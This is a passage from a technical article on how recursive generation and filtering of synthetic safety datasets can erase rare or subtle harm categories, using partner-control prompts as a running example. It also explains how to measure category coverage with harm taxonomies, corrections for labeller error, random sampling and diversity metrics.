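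The proof assumes that the original model already produces some of each favoured kind and that the two kinds do not overlap. It also assumes that everything outside them loses at least a fixed fraction of its share each round, so it eventually disappears. A rare harm therefore survives only if one of the rewards favours it. One reward for helpfulness and another for general safety would not specifically preserve prompts about partner control.

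Falahati and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, measuring variety by the entropy of the class shares, which has a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Entropy was 0.03 with one reward, 1.10 with two and 1.69 with five. But when one of two rewards governed only 30% of the selections, entropy was 0.04, so nearly all the images belonged to one class. For well-separated rewards, the theory predicts a mixture closer to 30:70, so a reward used only occasionally may protect less than the theorem suggests.

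In a test on ordinary text, researchers retrained a small language model for 30 rounds, selecting its answers for helpfulness, safety or both equally. Selecting for only one made the other worse. Selecting for both kept each at a competitive level and preserved more variety in wording, with about 60% of two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47–49% when selecting for only one. The researchers did not test whether any harm categories disappeared.

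Requiring every judge on a panel to approve each example protects subtle categories less than choosing one judge at random. Suppose three judges decide independently, and each accepts 80% of the examples in a subtle category and 95% of the rest. The ratio of the category's acceptance rate to that of the rest is 0.84 with one randomly chosen judge, but 0.60 when all three must agree. In practice, judges often make the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap. Even random choice helps a category recover only if at least one judge accepts its examples at a higher rate than the rest.

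### When verification helps

Several researchers argue that filtering is a defence against model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that it can work even with an imperfect verifier (a person or model that accepts or rejects synthetic examples). Their theory concerns a classifier trained on labels that another model has written. If the verifier keeps a fraction φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones, the classifier can learn the right answers as long as the generator's error rate is below

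1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can tolerate an error rate of up to 75%, because most of the labels that pass are still correct.

Their experiments show why selection is valuable. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that characterise a matrix. At least one of the model's 50 candidate answers to a problem was correct 60.4% of the time, but its first choice was correct only 19.2% of the time. Verification also helped when Llama-2 wrote news summaries, although the newer Llama-3 was worse at selecting them than Llama-2 itself. A developer therefore cannot assume a stronger model will be a better filter.

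The benefit of filtering can last over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), Yi, Liu and colleagues trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The final digits looked similar to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the output degraded badly. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites work in which a verified subset of synthetic data outperformed the full human-written dataset in some settings.

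The gains depend on the verifier's accuracy. Yi and colleagues prove that, in a simple regression model, repeated filtering moves the result towards the verifier's estimate of the truth. If that estimate is biased, early improvements may level off or reverse. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that mathematical reasoning improved and then declined when developers filtered by reward and used the same amount of data in each round. Increasing the amount each round made a decline less likely.

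A filter's effect also depends on its criterion. Riis proves, for simple next-word models, that filtering can preserve complex patterns in text if the filter requires patterns that the models would not produce unaided. But in a test on Conan Doyle's fiction, a filter that favoured text the model could easily continue made the writing more repetitive.

These results are compatible with the loss of rare harms because a filter can make labels more accurate and still reduce the share of rare harms in the data. For example, it might remove most mislabelled examples but also reject 10% of good fraud prompts and 30% of good partner-control prompts, which would make partner control rarer. The main theorem of Feng and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes two classes of equal size and a verifier that treats both alike.

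Yi and colleagues' theory divides the data into separate directions, which they compare to topics such as politics and sports. It keeps a fixed number of examples in each direction after filtering, so filtering can't shrink any of them. A developer can do much the same by generating examples for each harm category until enough have passed the filter. At a 70% acceptance rate, 1,000 accepted examples require about 1,430 candidates, compared with 1,110 at 90%. The extra candidates keep the category at its intended size, but the filter still determines which examples it contains.

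## Categories that keep their numbers and lose their subtle cases

If a developer fills a quota for every harm category, the number of examples with each label stays fixed, but what those examples ask for can still change. In the running example, a regenerated dataset may still have ten prompts labelled as covert control of a partner, but six of them might be ordinary harassment that a model has mislabelled, such as requests for insulting messages to send to an ex.

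This can happen gradually. If look-alikes replace 15% of the genuine prompts in each round, about four of the ten remain after six rounds. A developer who sees only the count will then underestimate the risk from drift. Under full replacement, ten examples have an 18% chance of disappearing within the next ten rounds, but four have a 50% chance.

Researchers have observed changes of this kind over several rounds in images, artificial data points, and biomedical and encyclopedia text. The closest evidence from safety data is a comparison of human-written and generated hate speech after a single round.

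### Rare images that lose their typical examples

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, measure count and content separately. In their experiments, each new model trains on 128 examples, of which a fixed number are real and fresh and the rest come from the previous model. The researchers track a rare region, which contains all the rare cases, and a smaller core inside it, which contains the most characteristic ones.

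They can also add random noise to the generated examples before the next model trains on them. The noise pushes some examples across a region's boundary, and the region's share changes as follows:

net change = inflow − outflow

This is simple accounting, so it applies to text as well. In the running example, six harassment prompts enter the partner-control category and six genuine partner-control prompts leave. The category stays the same size, but no genuine prompts replace the six it lost.

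The main noise experiment used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories. The researchers mixed T-shirts and tops with bags, and the bags made up 20% of the real data. A classifier decided which images were bags. The core consisted of the bags it scored at least as highly as the median real bag, so it included about half of the real bags. Each round used 72 fresh images and 56 generated ones.

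Noise raised the share of generated images labelled as bags by an average of 2.26 percentage points per round, because the classifier mislabelled some tops as bags. It lowered the share in the core, the typical bags, by 3.74 points. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but fewer than three in ten of those were typical, and the core's share had fallen to 57.4% of its level in the real data.

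Without noise, the core kept 81.9% of its share, so noise accounted for more than half of the loss. The closest equivalent to noise in a safety pipeline is probably a step that paraphrases or translates examples, which could also make them less distinctive.

The researchers repeated the process many times and counted how often the core ended below half its share in the real data.

| Fresh images per round, out of 128 | Noise | Runs | Core below half its real share |
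|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 192 | 42.2% |
| 72 | No | 576 | 8.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 192 | 35.4% |
| 112 | Yes | 576 | 7.8% |

The paper mainly aims to forecast these losses without running every sequence of models. The researchers trained many models for one round each, on data with different numbers of rare and core examples, and recorded what each model produced. They combined those results with the exact probabilities of drawing each count in later rounds. For the noisy runs with 72 fresh images, this method predicted a failure rate of 34.6%, close to the observed 35.4%. A simpler forecast, which assumed that a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, gave 21.0%. The basic drift calculation makes the same assumption, so it may also underestimate how quickly a category's content changes.

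In one setting of an experiment on artificial two-dimensional points, the core fell below half its real share in 44% of runs with moderate noise but in only 26% with stronger noise. The stronger noise probably pushed more of the common points into the core. Even a steady number of typical-looking examples therefore does not prove that the original kind has survived.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety data. The noise experiment on images covers only one pair of classes, and neither images nor points have meanings that depend on context. The core also consists of typical examples of the rare kind, whereas subtle harms are often atypical. The question "How do I see my wife's location on our family plan?" sits at the edge of any harassment category, close to ordinary technical support. Noise scattered the bags away from their centre, but a generator that favours likely wording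 would pull prompts towards the centre, keeping blatant harassment and losing the question about the family plan. A developer can still use the same accounting by treating the subtle prompts as the inner region and tracking them.

### Fluent answers with altered facts

Two experiments on language show content changing while the text still reads well. In *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters to answer medical research questions. Each model wrote new answers to the same 5,000 training questions, and the next model learned from those answers. The questions and their accompanying passages never changed, so every topic kept the same number of examples.

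The researchers repeatedly trained a control group of models on the original human answers. They tested both groups on the same 1,000 expert-labelled questions over four generations, the first of which was a model trained on human answers. They extracted the names of diseases and chemicals from each answer and compared them with those in the reference answer and the passage.

In the larger model, recursive training reduced the F1 score for disease names by 0.134, while the control group's score rose by 0.010. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when names are missing or extra.) The proportion of disease and chemical names that also appeared in the passage fell by 0.241 with recursive training and rose by 0.086 in the control group. Recursive training also lengthened answers from about 42 words to 60, while the control group's became slightly shorter. The smaller model showed the same pattern for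 both groups of names, with smaller declines.

Repeated training on human answers in the control group did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that the model-written answers caused most of the change. The evidence that the answers became wrong is weaker. The comparison required identical wording, so it counted correct synonyms as mismatches, and longer answers have more room for extra names. The researchers say such mismatches do not prove medical error without expert review. They also used only two random seeds for each model size.

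Refusals in a safety dataset could change in a similar way if a developer keeps the prompts and regenerates only the answers. All ten partner-control prompts would remain, but the refusals might stop mentioning consent and become general advice about online safety. The biomedical study did not test refusals, so this is an inference.

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which a model becomes confidently wrong. They repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, on Wikipedia text that was 25%, 50% or 100% model-written continuations. After each round of training, they tested it on 100 questions from each of five subjects, including geography and world religions.

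One study divides the decline into three stages. The model first keeps its knowledge, then gives well-formed but false answers, and finally stops following instructions. In one test, the model had to use a historical passage to say why the Spanish came to the Americas. With 25% synthetic data, it initially gave the correct answer, to expand Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. By the sixth generation, it answered that the Spanish were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of 0.936. A check on grammar or confidence would have missed the change. With only synthetic data, the output became repetitive and then gibberish, which is much easier to notice.

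The loss also depended on the subject of the training text. When the researchers trained the model on passages chosen for their similarity to questions about world religions, its accuracy on that subject fell about 15 times more slowly than when they used general Wikipedia text. Training data on common harms may therefore do little to preserve a generator's accuracy on rare ones.

This study is less convincing than the biomedical one. None of the three mixtures consisted only of real text, so some of the decline may have come from repeated fine-tuning. Every run also supposedly started from the same unmodified model, but in the example answers, the run with 100% synthetic data began with a different answer from the other two.

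### Generated and human hate speech

Hate speech datasets are safety data because developers use them to train classifiers that detect harmful text. Comparisons of generated and human-written text show how a generator can change a category's content in one round without changing its label.

Generated abuse often relies on a few obvious words. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021) found that hateful terms typically appeared only a few times in the original tweets but far more often in the generated ones, which also included some that the originals lacked. But the researchers warned that existing models had a limited understanding of sarcasm and implicit hate, which often contain no such terms.

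Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, found similar repetition in newer models. They had five language models rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones and compared the results with toxic sentences written by people. The human data contained 390 distinct insults, and the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, produced 367 distinct insults when it rewrote neutral versions of the human-written sentences, but it used one swear word more than 15,000 times. The most common insult in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

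The researchers then trained models to turn toxic text into polite text. Training on human data gave a combined score of 0.481 for politeness, fluency and preservation of meaning. Training on generated versions of the same sentences gave 0.428 to 0.459, and scores were lower still when the generators started from negative film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues mainly blame the narrow vocabulary, but their figures only partly support this. A set based on film reviews had 386 distinct insults but scored 0.338, while a set based on the neutral sentences had 293 and scored 0.451. They also report that adding abuse to already negative reviews distorted their meaning, which may explain much of the difference.

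Generators can also make harmful text too mild. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that SentiGAN, an older text generator, often wrote text that was less toxic than its training data, especially when that data was only mildly toxic. The ToxiGAN method preserved the intended toxicity better. Either exaggeration or softening would remove subtle cases of partner control. Such a case might turn into a request for spyware to stalk a wife, or into a question about how a family can share locations with everyone's consent.

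An automatic label check may not correct the loss of subtle cases, since *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services rely heavily on words for identity groups and struggle with implicit hate.

However, subtle examples can survive a single round of generation if developers explicitly ask for them. Almost all the machine-generated statements in *ToxiGen* (2022) are implicit because *ToxiGen* set out to produce implicit hate speech. Subtle examples seem much more likely to be lost when the prompt gives only a broad category such as harassment. These comparisons cover only one round, so they do not show whether later rounds would make the loss worse.

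Generated data can also cover the groups that hate speech attacks better than human data does. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *PersonaHate* that the ten least common target groups together make up only 2.7% of the labelled examples in HateXplain, a widely used human-written dataset. They used eight language models and descriptions of many different speakers to generate 791,000 samples about 34 groups, then selected 67,000 for a balanced training set. The speaker descriptions made the samples more varied in wording and meaning than direct prompting did. A small classifier trained on the balanced set averaged an F1 of about 77.5% on four outside benchmarks.

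Balancing the groups does not ensure variety within each one. A dataset may contain 2,000 examples about every group but associate each group with a single stereotype or insult. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) addresses this with about 364,000 synthetic posts, designed so that no expression is tied to a particular target. Adding them to the training data helped classifiers recognise hate speech in unfamiliar expressions without reducing performance on familiar data. A developer could likewise vary the relationships and technologies in examples of covert control, so that a classifier does not learn to recognise only cases involving husbands and phones.

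Casula and Tonelli (2025), in *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness*, paid particular attention to kinds of hate speech that existing datasets rarely cover, such as ableism and ageism. They found that the benefits of synthetic data varied widely between target groups, and that simpler ways of expanding the data sometimes improved classification more than advanced language models did.

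A classifier can also score well when the generated examples it was trained on are poor. In *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), two annotators examined 1,120 generated texts from 16 setups. T5, one of the generators, gave its best classification results in a setup where the annotators judged none of the sentences realistic. Some unrealistic examples evidently help a classifier, so a developer who checks a category only by training a classifier on it could miss that the category no longer contains anything a person would plausibly write.

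## Measuring coverage against a harm taxonomy

A developer who wants to know whether regeneration has removed any harms from the data can sort each round's examples by harm category and count them. The counts depend on the harm taxonomy, how often the model or person assigning the categories makes mistakes, and how many prompts people check. Even accurate counts will not show whether the examples within a category have changed.

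The evidence that harm categories are very unequal in size comes from safety test sets and a large collection of general instructions. The limits of an audit follow from mathematics and apply to any kind of data.

### Three measures of coverage

Suppose a taxonomy has K categories, and nᵢ is the number of examples in category i. The simplest measure is the fraction of categories with at least m examples:

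coverage = (number of categories with nᵢ ≥ m) / K

If the coverage threshold m is 1, a category with a single example counts as covered, although drift would probably remove it within ten rounds of full replacement. A category with 50 examples would almost certainly survive, so 50 is a more useful threshold for a dataset that will seed further rounds.

In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), researchers used a version of this measure to compare the rules that AI companies set for their users. They gave half a point to any category that a policy mentioned without elaboration. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each scored above 70% on a list of 45 categories. The researchers warn that higher coverage is not always better, because some categories, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese rules that they regard as censorship.

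A developer can take such judgements into account by giving each category a weight wᵢ:

weighted coverage = (sum of wᵢ over categories with nᵢ ≥ m) / (sum of all wᵢ)

Suppose 18 of a taxonomy's 20 categories have at least 50 examples, while partner control has ten and nerve agents have four. Plain coverage is 90%. If nerve agents have a weight of ten, partner control three and every other category one, weighted coverage is 58%. The weights are a matter of opinion, so a developer should set them before looking at the counts.

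Neither measure shows whether a category has shrunk while staying above the threshold. For that, a developer can compare its share with its share of a reference set:

relative share = (nᵢ / N) / (rᵢ / R)

Here N and R are the sizes of the dataset and the reference set, and rᵢ is the number of reference examples in the category. If ten of 2,000 human-written reference prompts concern partner control, but only ten of 10,000 generated prompts do, the relative share is 0.2. This figure is imprecise because the counts are small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.48.

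A relative share can also fall when nothing has disappeared, for example because the developer has added many fraud prompts.

### Taxonomies in use

*AILuminate* (2025) introduced an MLCommons benchmark that tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has more than 24,000 test prompts per language, half of them private, and publishes results for English and French. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the benchmark's ratings of several frontier models.

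Meta's Llama Guard models are guardrail classifiers that also name the category of harm. *Llama Guard 4 12B* has 14 categories, 13 from an MLCommons taxonomy and one for abuse of tools that run code. A similar classifier, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, has 23.

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) merges the categories of earlier test sets into 44 to test whether models refuse harmful requests. The AIR 2024 taxonomy is much longer because it includes every risk that its creators found in eight government policies and 16 company policies.

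| Taxonomy | Categories | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate v1.0 | 12 | Grading chatbots |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 | Classifying prompts and responses |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 23 | Classifying prompts and responses in nine languages |
| SORRY-Bench | 44, in 4 domains | Testing refusals |
| AIR 2024 | 314, under 45, 16 and 4 broader headings | Comparing government and company policies |

The choice of taxonomy can greatly change a coverage score. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark built on the AIR taxonomy, one of the four broadest headings contains 145 of the 314 detailed categories but only eight of the 45 categories one level up. A dataset that covered every category except those under that heading would have 54% coverage at the detailed level and 82% at the level above. Weights can correct for this, but only if the developer notices how finely the taxonomy divides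 each subject.

Categories with the same name may also cover different harms. *AILuminate* includes election advice under specialised advice, whereas Llama Guard has a separate category for false information about voting. A dataset could therefore appear to lose examples of specialised advice when a developer switches from *AILuminate*'s taxonomy to Llama Guard's.

Taxonomies change between versions. *R-Judge* (2024) lists six categories for the first Llama Guard and 11 for the second, and the third and fourth versions have 14. To compare rounds, a developer needs to relabel the data from every round with the same version. The wording of the categories should also stay fixed, because their descriptions are part of Llama Guard's prompt, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that users can customise them to change how the model classifies.

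### How unequal the categories are

Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the prompts of ten earlier safety test sets into their 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and system intrusion had far more prompts than self-harm, animal-related crimes or violations of personal privacy. Fraud prompts outnumbered self-harm prompts by more than three to one according to the abstract, but by nearly three to one according to the introduction. After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor prompts, many categories had too few left for a balanced benchmark, so they wrote new prompts to reach ten per category.

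These are test sets, and their imbalance did not come from repeated generation. But a developer who used similar data as seeds would start with some categories already close to disappearing. Over ten rounds of full replacement, drift removes a category with 30 examples about 0.6% of the time and one with ten examples about 18% of the time.

A later count shows even larger gaps, though in general instruction data. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) generated SynthQuestions, a collection of a million instructions based on web documents. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.32% of them as potentially harmful. The table gives each harm category's share, the number of examples expected in a random sample of 10,000, and the chance that the sample would contain none.

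| Category | Share of SynthQuestions | Expected in 10,000 | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 3.60% | 360 | under 1% |
| Intellectual property | 0.158% | 15.8 | under 1% |
| Defamation | 0.151% | 15.1 | under 1% |
| Elections | 0.098% | 9.8 | under 1% |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.068% | 6.8 | under 1% |
| Sexual content | 0.059% | 5.9 | under 1% |
| Child exploitation | 0.036% | 3.6 | 3% |
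| Privacy | 0.034% | 3.4 | 3% |
| Violent crimes | 0.028% | 2.8 | 6% |
| Hate | 0.027% | 2.7 | 7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.022% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Self-harm | 0.013% | 1.3 | 27% |
| Sex crimes | 0.011% | 1.1 | 33% |

Specialised advice accounts for about five-sixths of everything flagged and is more than 300 times as common as sex crimes. Zhu and colleagues consider most of it not directly harmful, since it includes ordinary medical, legal and financial questions. Even without it, the largest remaining category is 14 times the size of the smallest.

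In the full million, every category has more than 100 examples, so coverage at a threshold of 100 is 100%. In a random sample of 10,000, only three of the 13 categories would be expected to have at least ten examples, and on average about one category would have none. A developer who drew seeds from general instructions without regard to category could lose every example of a major harm before the first round.

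The table shows what the labeller flagged, which may differ greatly from what the instructions contain. On Meta's test of English prompts, reported in *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the labeller wrongly flagged 5.7% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 57,000 harmless instructions in a million, more than the 43,200 it flagged in total. Its error rate on these instructions must therefore have been lower, but many of the flags may still be mistakes.

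### Turning a list into a grid

A harm category can have plenty of examples and still have none in Hindi, none phrased as a question, or none that are subtle. Developers can check for these gaps by dividing each category by severity, language and phrasing.

Dividing a harm category along several dimensions quickly produces a grid with more cells than examples. If a developer divides partner control into blatant and subtle cases, three languages, and questions and commands, the category has 12 cells. Its ten prompts leave at least two of them empty, but the category still counts as present.

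SORRY-Bench is a larger example. Xie and colleagues wrote its 440 basic prompts as commands, then produced 20 variants of each, including questions, slang, misspellings, coded text and translations into languages such as Tamil and French. Counting the original form, the 44 categories and 21 forms make a grid of 924 cells. If a developer spread 10,000 prompts evenly over the grid, each category would have about 227 prompts, but each cell only about 11. After ten rounds of full replacement, all 44 categories would almost certainly still contain prompts, but drift would have emptied about 140 cells.

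A developer can refill empty cells by rewriting prompts from other cells, as Xie and colleagues did to create their 8,800 variants. This changes the language and style but adds no new kinds of request, so all 21 versions of their prompt set contain the same ten requests per category. If none of those ten involves a shared tablet, none of the variants will either.

Translation can also miss harms that are specific to a place. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes a project in which Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, wrote new Hindi prompts because the main suppliers relied on machine translation. The project covered only hate and sex-related crimes, so it added no Hindi prompts for the other ten categories.

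### What a labeller's errors hide

Suppose a labeller recognises 80% of partner-control prompts (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of all other prompts (its false-positive rate). In the hypothetical dataset of 10,000 prompts, it will flag about eight of the ten real cases and 100 of the others, or about 108 in total. If regeneration removes all ten real cases, the labeller will still flag about 100 prompts.

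The developer is unlikely to notice a fall from 108 flagged prompts to 100. Each round contains new prompts, so the number of false alarms varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about ten. In roughly 30% of comparisons, the labeller would flag at least as many prompts in the round without the category as in the round with it. If partner control made up 0.1% of the first round, the developer would need about 260,000 prompts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting its loss with a conventional statistical test.

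If the developer knows the sensitivity s and the false-positive rate f, there is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

estimated true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

With 108 flags in 10,000, the formula gives (0.0108 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 0.1%, which is correct. But it removes only the average effect of the errors. Chance variation remains, and dividing by s − f makes it slightly larger. The 95% confidence interval for the number of real prompts is about 10 ± 26, so the data are compatible with anything from 0 to 36.

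The correction also requires knowing the error rates very accurately. If the true false-positive rate is 1.1% and the developer assumes 1%, the formula will give an estimate of about 13 partner-control prompts in a dataset that has none. Measuring the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 prompts that people have confirmed do not belong to the category, which is more work than checking the entire dataset by hand.

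Published error rates are a poor substitute because they depend on the test. Meta's page for Llama Guard 3 reports a sensitivity of 93% and a false-positive rate of 4% on English responses. The page for Llama Guard 4 compares the two models on another internal test, and its figures imply a sensitivity of 65% and a false-positive rate of 14% for Llama Guard 3. If a developer used the first pair of rates to correct results from a dataset where the second pair applied, the formula would give an estimate of 11% harmful examples even if none were harmful.

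Error rates also vary between cells. On the later test, Llama Guard 4 detected 69% of unsafe responses in English but an average of 43% in seven other languages. A developer who used the same correction for every language would underestimate the number of examples in the non-English cells.

An audit is much easier when the false-positive rate is well below the category's share of the data. Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.011% of SynthQuestions as sex crimes, so its false-positive rate for that category there can't have been much higher than 0.011%. If a partner-control labeller had a rate that low, it would flag about nine prompts with the ten present and one without them. A labeller probably makes more mistakes on safety data, where the other prompts include similar harms such as harassment and stalking.

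People can also check the prompts that the labeller flags. In the original example, a reviewer who read all 108 flagged prompts would find about eight real cases, and a reviewer who read the 100 from the next round would find none. This takes little time and makes the loss obvious. But it does not recover the cases that the labeller misses, which are probably the subtle ones. If the labeller recognises requests for spyware but not the question about the family plan, the reviewer will never see that question.

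### How many prompts people need to check

Reviewers can avoid the labeller's blind spots by reading randomly chosen prompts. The chance that n random prompts all miss a category with share p is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the drift calculation. If a category's share is 0.1%, reviewers need to read 2,995 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one example. The number needed for that chance is approximately 3/p, or about 27,000 prompts for the rarest category in the SynthQuestions table.

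In a dataset of only 10,000 prompts with ten real cases, about 2,600 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the reviewer never reads the same prompt twice, but that is still more than a quarter of the data. If the taxonomy has 20 categories this rare, a reviewer would need about 6,000 checks in a large dataset for the same chance of finding at least one example of each.

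These numbers apply only to finding a category. Estimating its size takes far more work, since a reviewer needs about 15 examples to estimate its share to within roughly 50% of the true value. If the category makes up 0.1% of the data, finding that many examples takes about 15,000 checks.

A search that finds nothing sets an upper limit on the category's share. If a reviewer reads 3,000 random prompts and finds no examples of partner control, the developer can be 95% confident that its share is below 0.1%. But a dataset of a million prompts could still contain hundreds of examples. The developer can lower the limit by combining the two methods, so that one reviewer reads everything the labeller flags and another reads a random sample of the rest.

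### Estimating what a sample has missed

A reviewer who has sorted a sample of prompts may want to know how many kinds of harm in the dataset it failed to include. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this from the categories that appear only once. If a sample of n examples contains N₁ categories with exactly one example each, the estimate is

chance that the next example belongs to an unseen category ≈ N₁ / n

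The reasoning is that any of the n examples could have been the last one drawn. If the last example is the only member of its category, that category was unseen until it appeared. This is true for N₁ of the n examples.

Suppose a reviewer sorts 1,000 prompts into detailed subcategories and finds 12 subcategories that occur only once. The next prompt then has about a 1.2% chance of belonging to a subcategory the reviewer hasn't seen. A related formula, Chao1, estimates a lower bound on the number of unseen subcategories as N₁²/(2N₂), where N₁ is the number that occur once and N₂ is the number that occur twice. If six occur twice, at least 12 are probably unseen, each with an average share of about 0.1% of prompts. The method doesn't require a complete taxonomy, but reviewers must agree on when two prompts belong to the same subcategory.

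Good–Turing estimation describes only the source of the sample. If the generator never writes about partner control, or a filter always rejects it, the category cannot appear in a sample from that pipeline, however large, and adds nothing to the estimate.

The Good–Turing estimate can fall as rare harms disappear. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 prompts contains 100 subcategories with one prompt each, and all the others are large. The estimate is 1%. After ten rounds of full replacement, drift will have removed about 84 of the 100, and only about two of the survivors will have exactly one prompt, so the estimate falls to 0.02%. A developer who did not know the dataset's history might conclude that almost nothing was missing.

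The method is more informative when a developer applies it to a separate source, such as real user requests or prompts written by people. If many categories in that collection have only one example, this suggests that the collection is still too small to serve as a reference set.

### Harms that the taxonomy does not list

A dataset can cover every category in a taxonomy and still lack an important harm, because measures of coverage can't include a harm that has no category. The first Llama Guard taxonomy had six categories, including violence and hate, illegal weapons, and criminal planning, but none for privacy or defamation. A dataset could have covered all six without an example of either. *Llama Guard* (2023) presents the list as a sample, not a comprehensive account of risk.

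Longer and more careful lists have the same problem. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes ten weeks of work on a taxonomy, including interviews with 12 civil society experts and a review of more than 25 existing taxonomies. The researchers still expected to update it frequently. The AIR 2024 paper also calls its taxonomy a work in progress. It notes that government policies often leave out specific risks such as the promotion of self-harm, so a list based only on those policies could have missed that risk.

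Some harms are difficult to list because they develop over several messages. The AILuminate safety benchmark tests one prompt and one response at a time, and MLCommons excludes hazards that require a longer context or repeated interaction. A controlling partner might make a series of requests that could each look harmless alone: first how location sharing works, then how to turn off its notifications, and later how to explain a message that only the other person should have seen.

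In other cases, a broad category hides the loss. Harassment, for example, could still appear well covered after examples of partner control have disappeared. Narrower categories would reveal the gap, but each would contain fewer examples, and labelling would be harder.

Xie and colleagues looked for gaps in their taxonomy by having GPT-4 label any prompt that did not fit a category as "Others". Four of the researchers read each of these prompts and decided whether to add a category or split an existing one. They repeated this until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. The method can reveal a harm missing from the taxonomy only if the harm is in the data and the labeller does not force it into an existing category. If a developer builds the taxonomy from data that have already been through several rounds of regeneration, a harm may be missing from both the data and the taxonomy.

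New categories therefore have to come partly from outside the dataset. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) notes that most safety benchmarks start with categories and then find or write prompts to match. It suggests that red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, could instead create their own categories, which researchers would later standardise. Someone who has worked with victims of domestic abuse might add a category for partner control even if no prompt in the dataset mentioned it.

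## What diversity metrics detect and what they miss

A diversity metric is a number that summarises how varied a dataset is. A developer can calculate most of these metrics for every round without labelling prompts by harm category. But a metric may stay level, or even rise, in the round when the dataset loses its last prompt about controlling a partner.

Researchers have tested diversity metrics on everyday sentences, Wikipedia text, mathematics problems and general instructions. Some metrics performed better than others, but none of the tests used safety data or measured the loss of a rare harm. A developer therefore has to infer from the tests and the metrics' formulas how the metrics would behave on a safety dataset.

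### Variety in wording

The simplest metrics count repeated phrases. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and distinct-n is the number of different n-grams as a proportion of all n-grams:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes a version that adds up this ratio for runs of one to four words. It also describes self-BLEU, which compares each text with the others using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many runs of words one text shares with another. A low average means the wording varies across the texts.

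The compression ratio measures repetition using a file compressor such as gzip, which shortens repeated text and so shrinks a repetitive dataset more than a varied one. *SPA* (2026) divides the compressed size by the original size, so a lower ratio means more repetition. If the original size is divided by the compressed size instead, a higher ratio means more repetition.

The amount of text affects all these scores. Distinct-n usually falls as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws in a text of the same length. *SPA* cuts every text to 100 words before comparing them.

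Even when prompts have equal lengths, wording metrics can barely change when a rare harm disappears. Suppose each of the 10,000 prompts in the hypothetical dataset has 12 words, and so 11 word pairs. If 30,000 of the 110,000 pairs are distinct, distinct-2 is 0.273. The ten partner-control prompts contain 110 pairs. Even if none of those pairs occurs elsewhere, losing them lowers distinct-2 only to 0.272. If the generator also rewrites 1,000 fraud prompts so that each adds two new word pairs, distinct-2 rises to 0.290 despite the loss.

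A dataset can also have repetitive wording when no harm is missing. Suppose a developer writes one prompt for each of the 314 detailed categories in the AIR 2024 taxonomy, and every prompt has the same eight opening words followed by two words that name the harm. Distinct-2 is then at most about 0.22, although the dataset covers every category. A set of 314 prompts about fraud, written by different people, would probably score much higher. The repetition is still a problem because a classifier might learn to recognise the opening words instead of the harms, but adding categories would not fix it.

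### Variety in meaning

Other metrics compare meanings by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. The most common of these metrics is the average distance between two examples:

average distance = (sum of the distances between all pairs) / (number of pairs)

This metric also gives rare harms little weight. Only about 0.2% of the pairs in the hypothetical dataset include a partner-control prompt, so replacing all ten of these prompts would hardly change the average.

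The embedding model also affects the result. If it places the question about the family plan close to ordinary technical support questions, replacing that question with a harmless one will barely change the average.

### Hill numbers and the weight of rare categories

Ecologists have a family of metrics, called Hill numbers, that make the weight of rare categories explicit. If category i has share pᵢ, the Hill number of order q is

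D_q = (sum of pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

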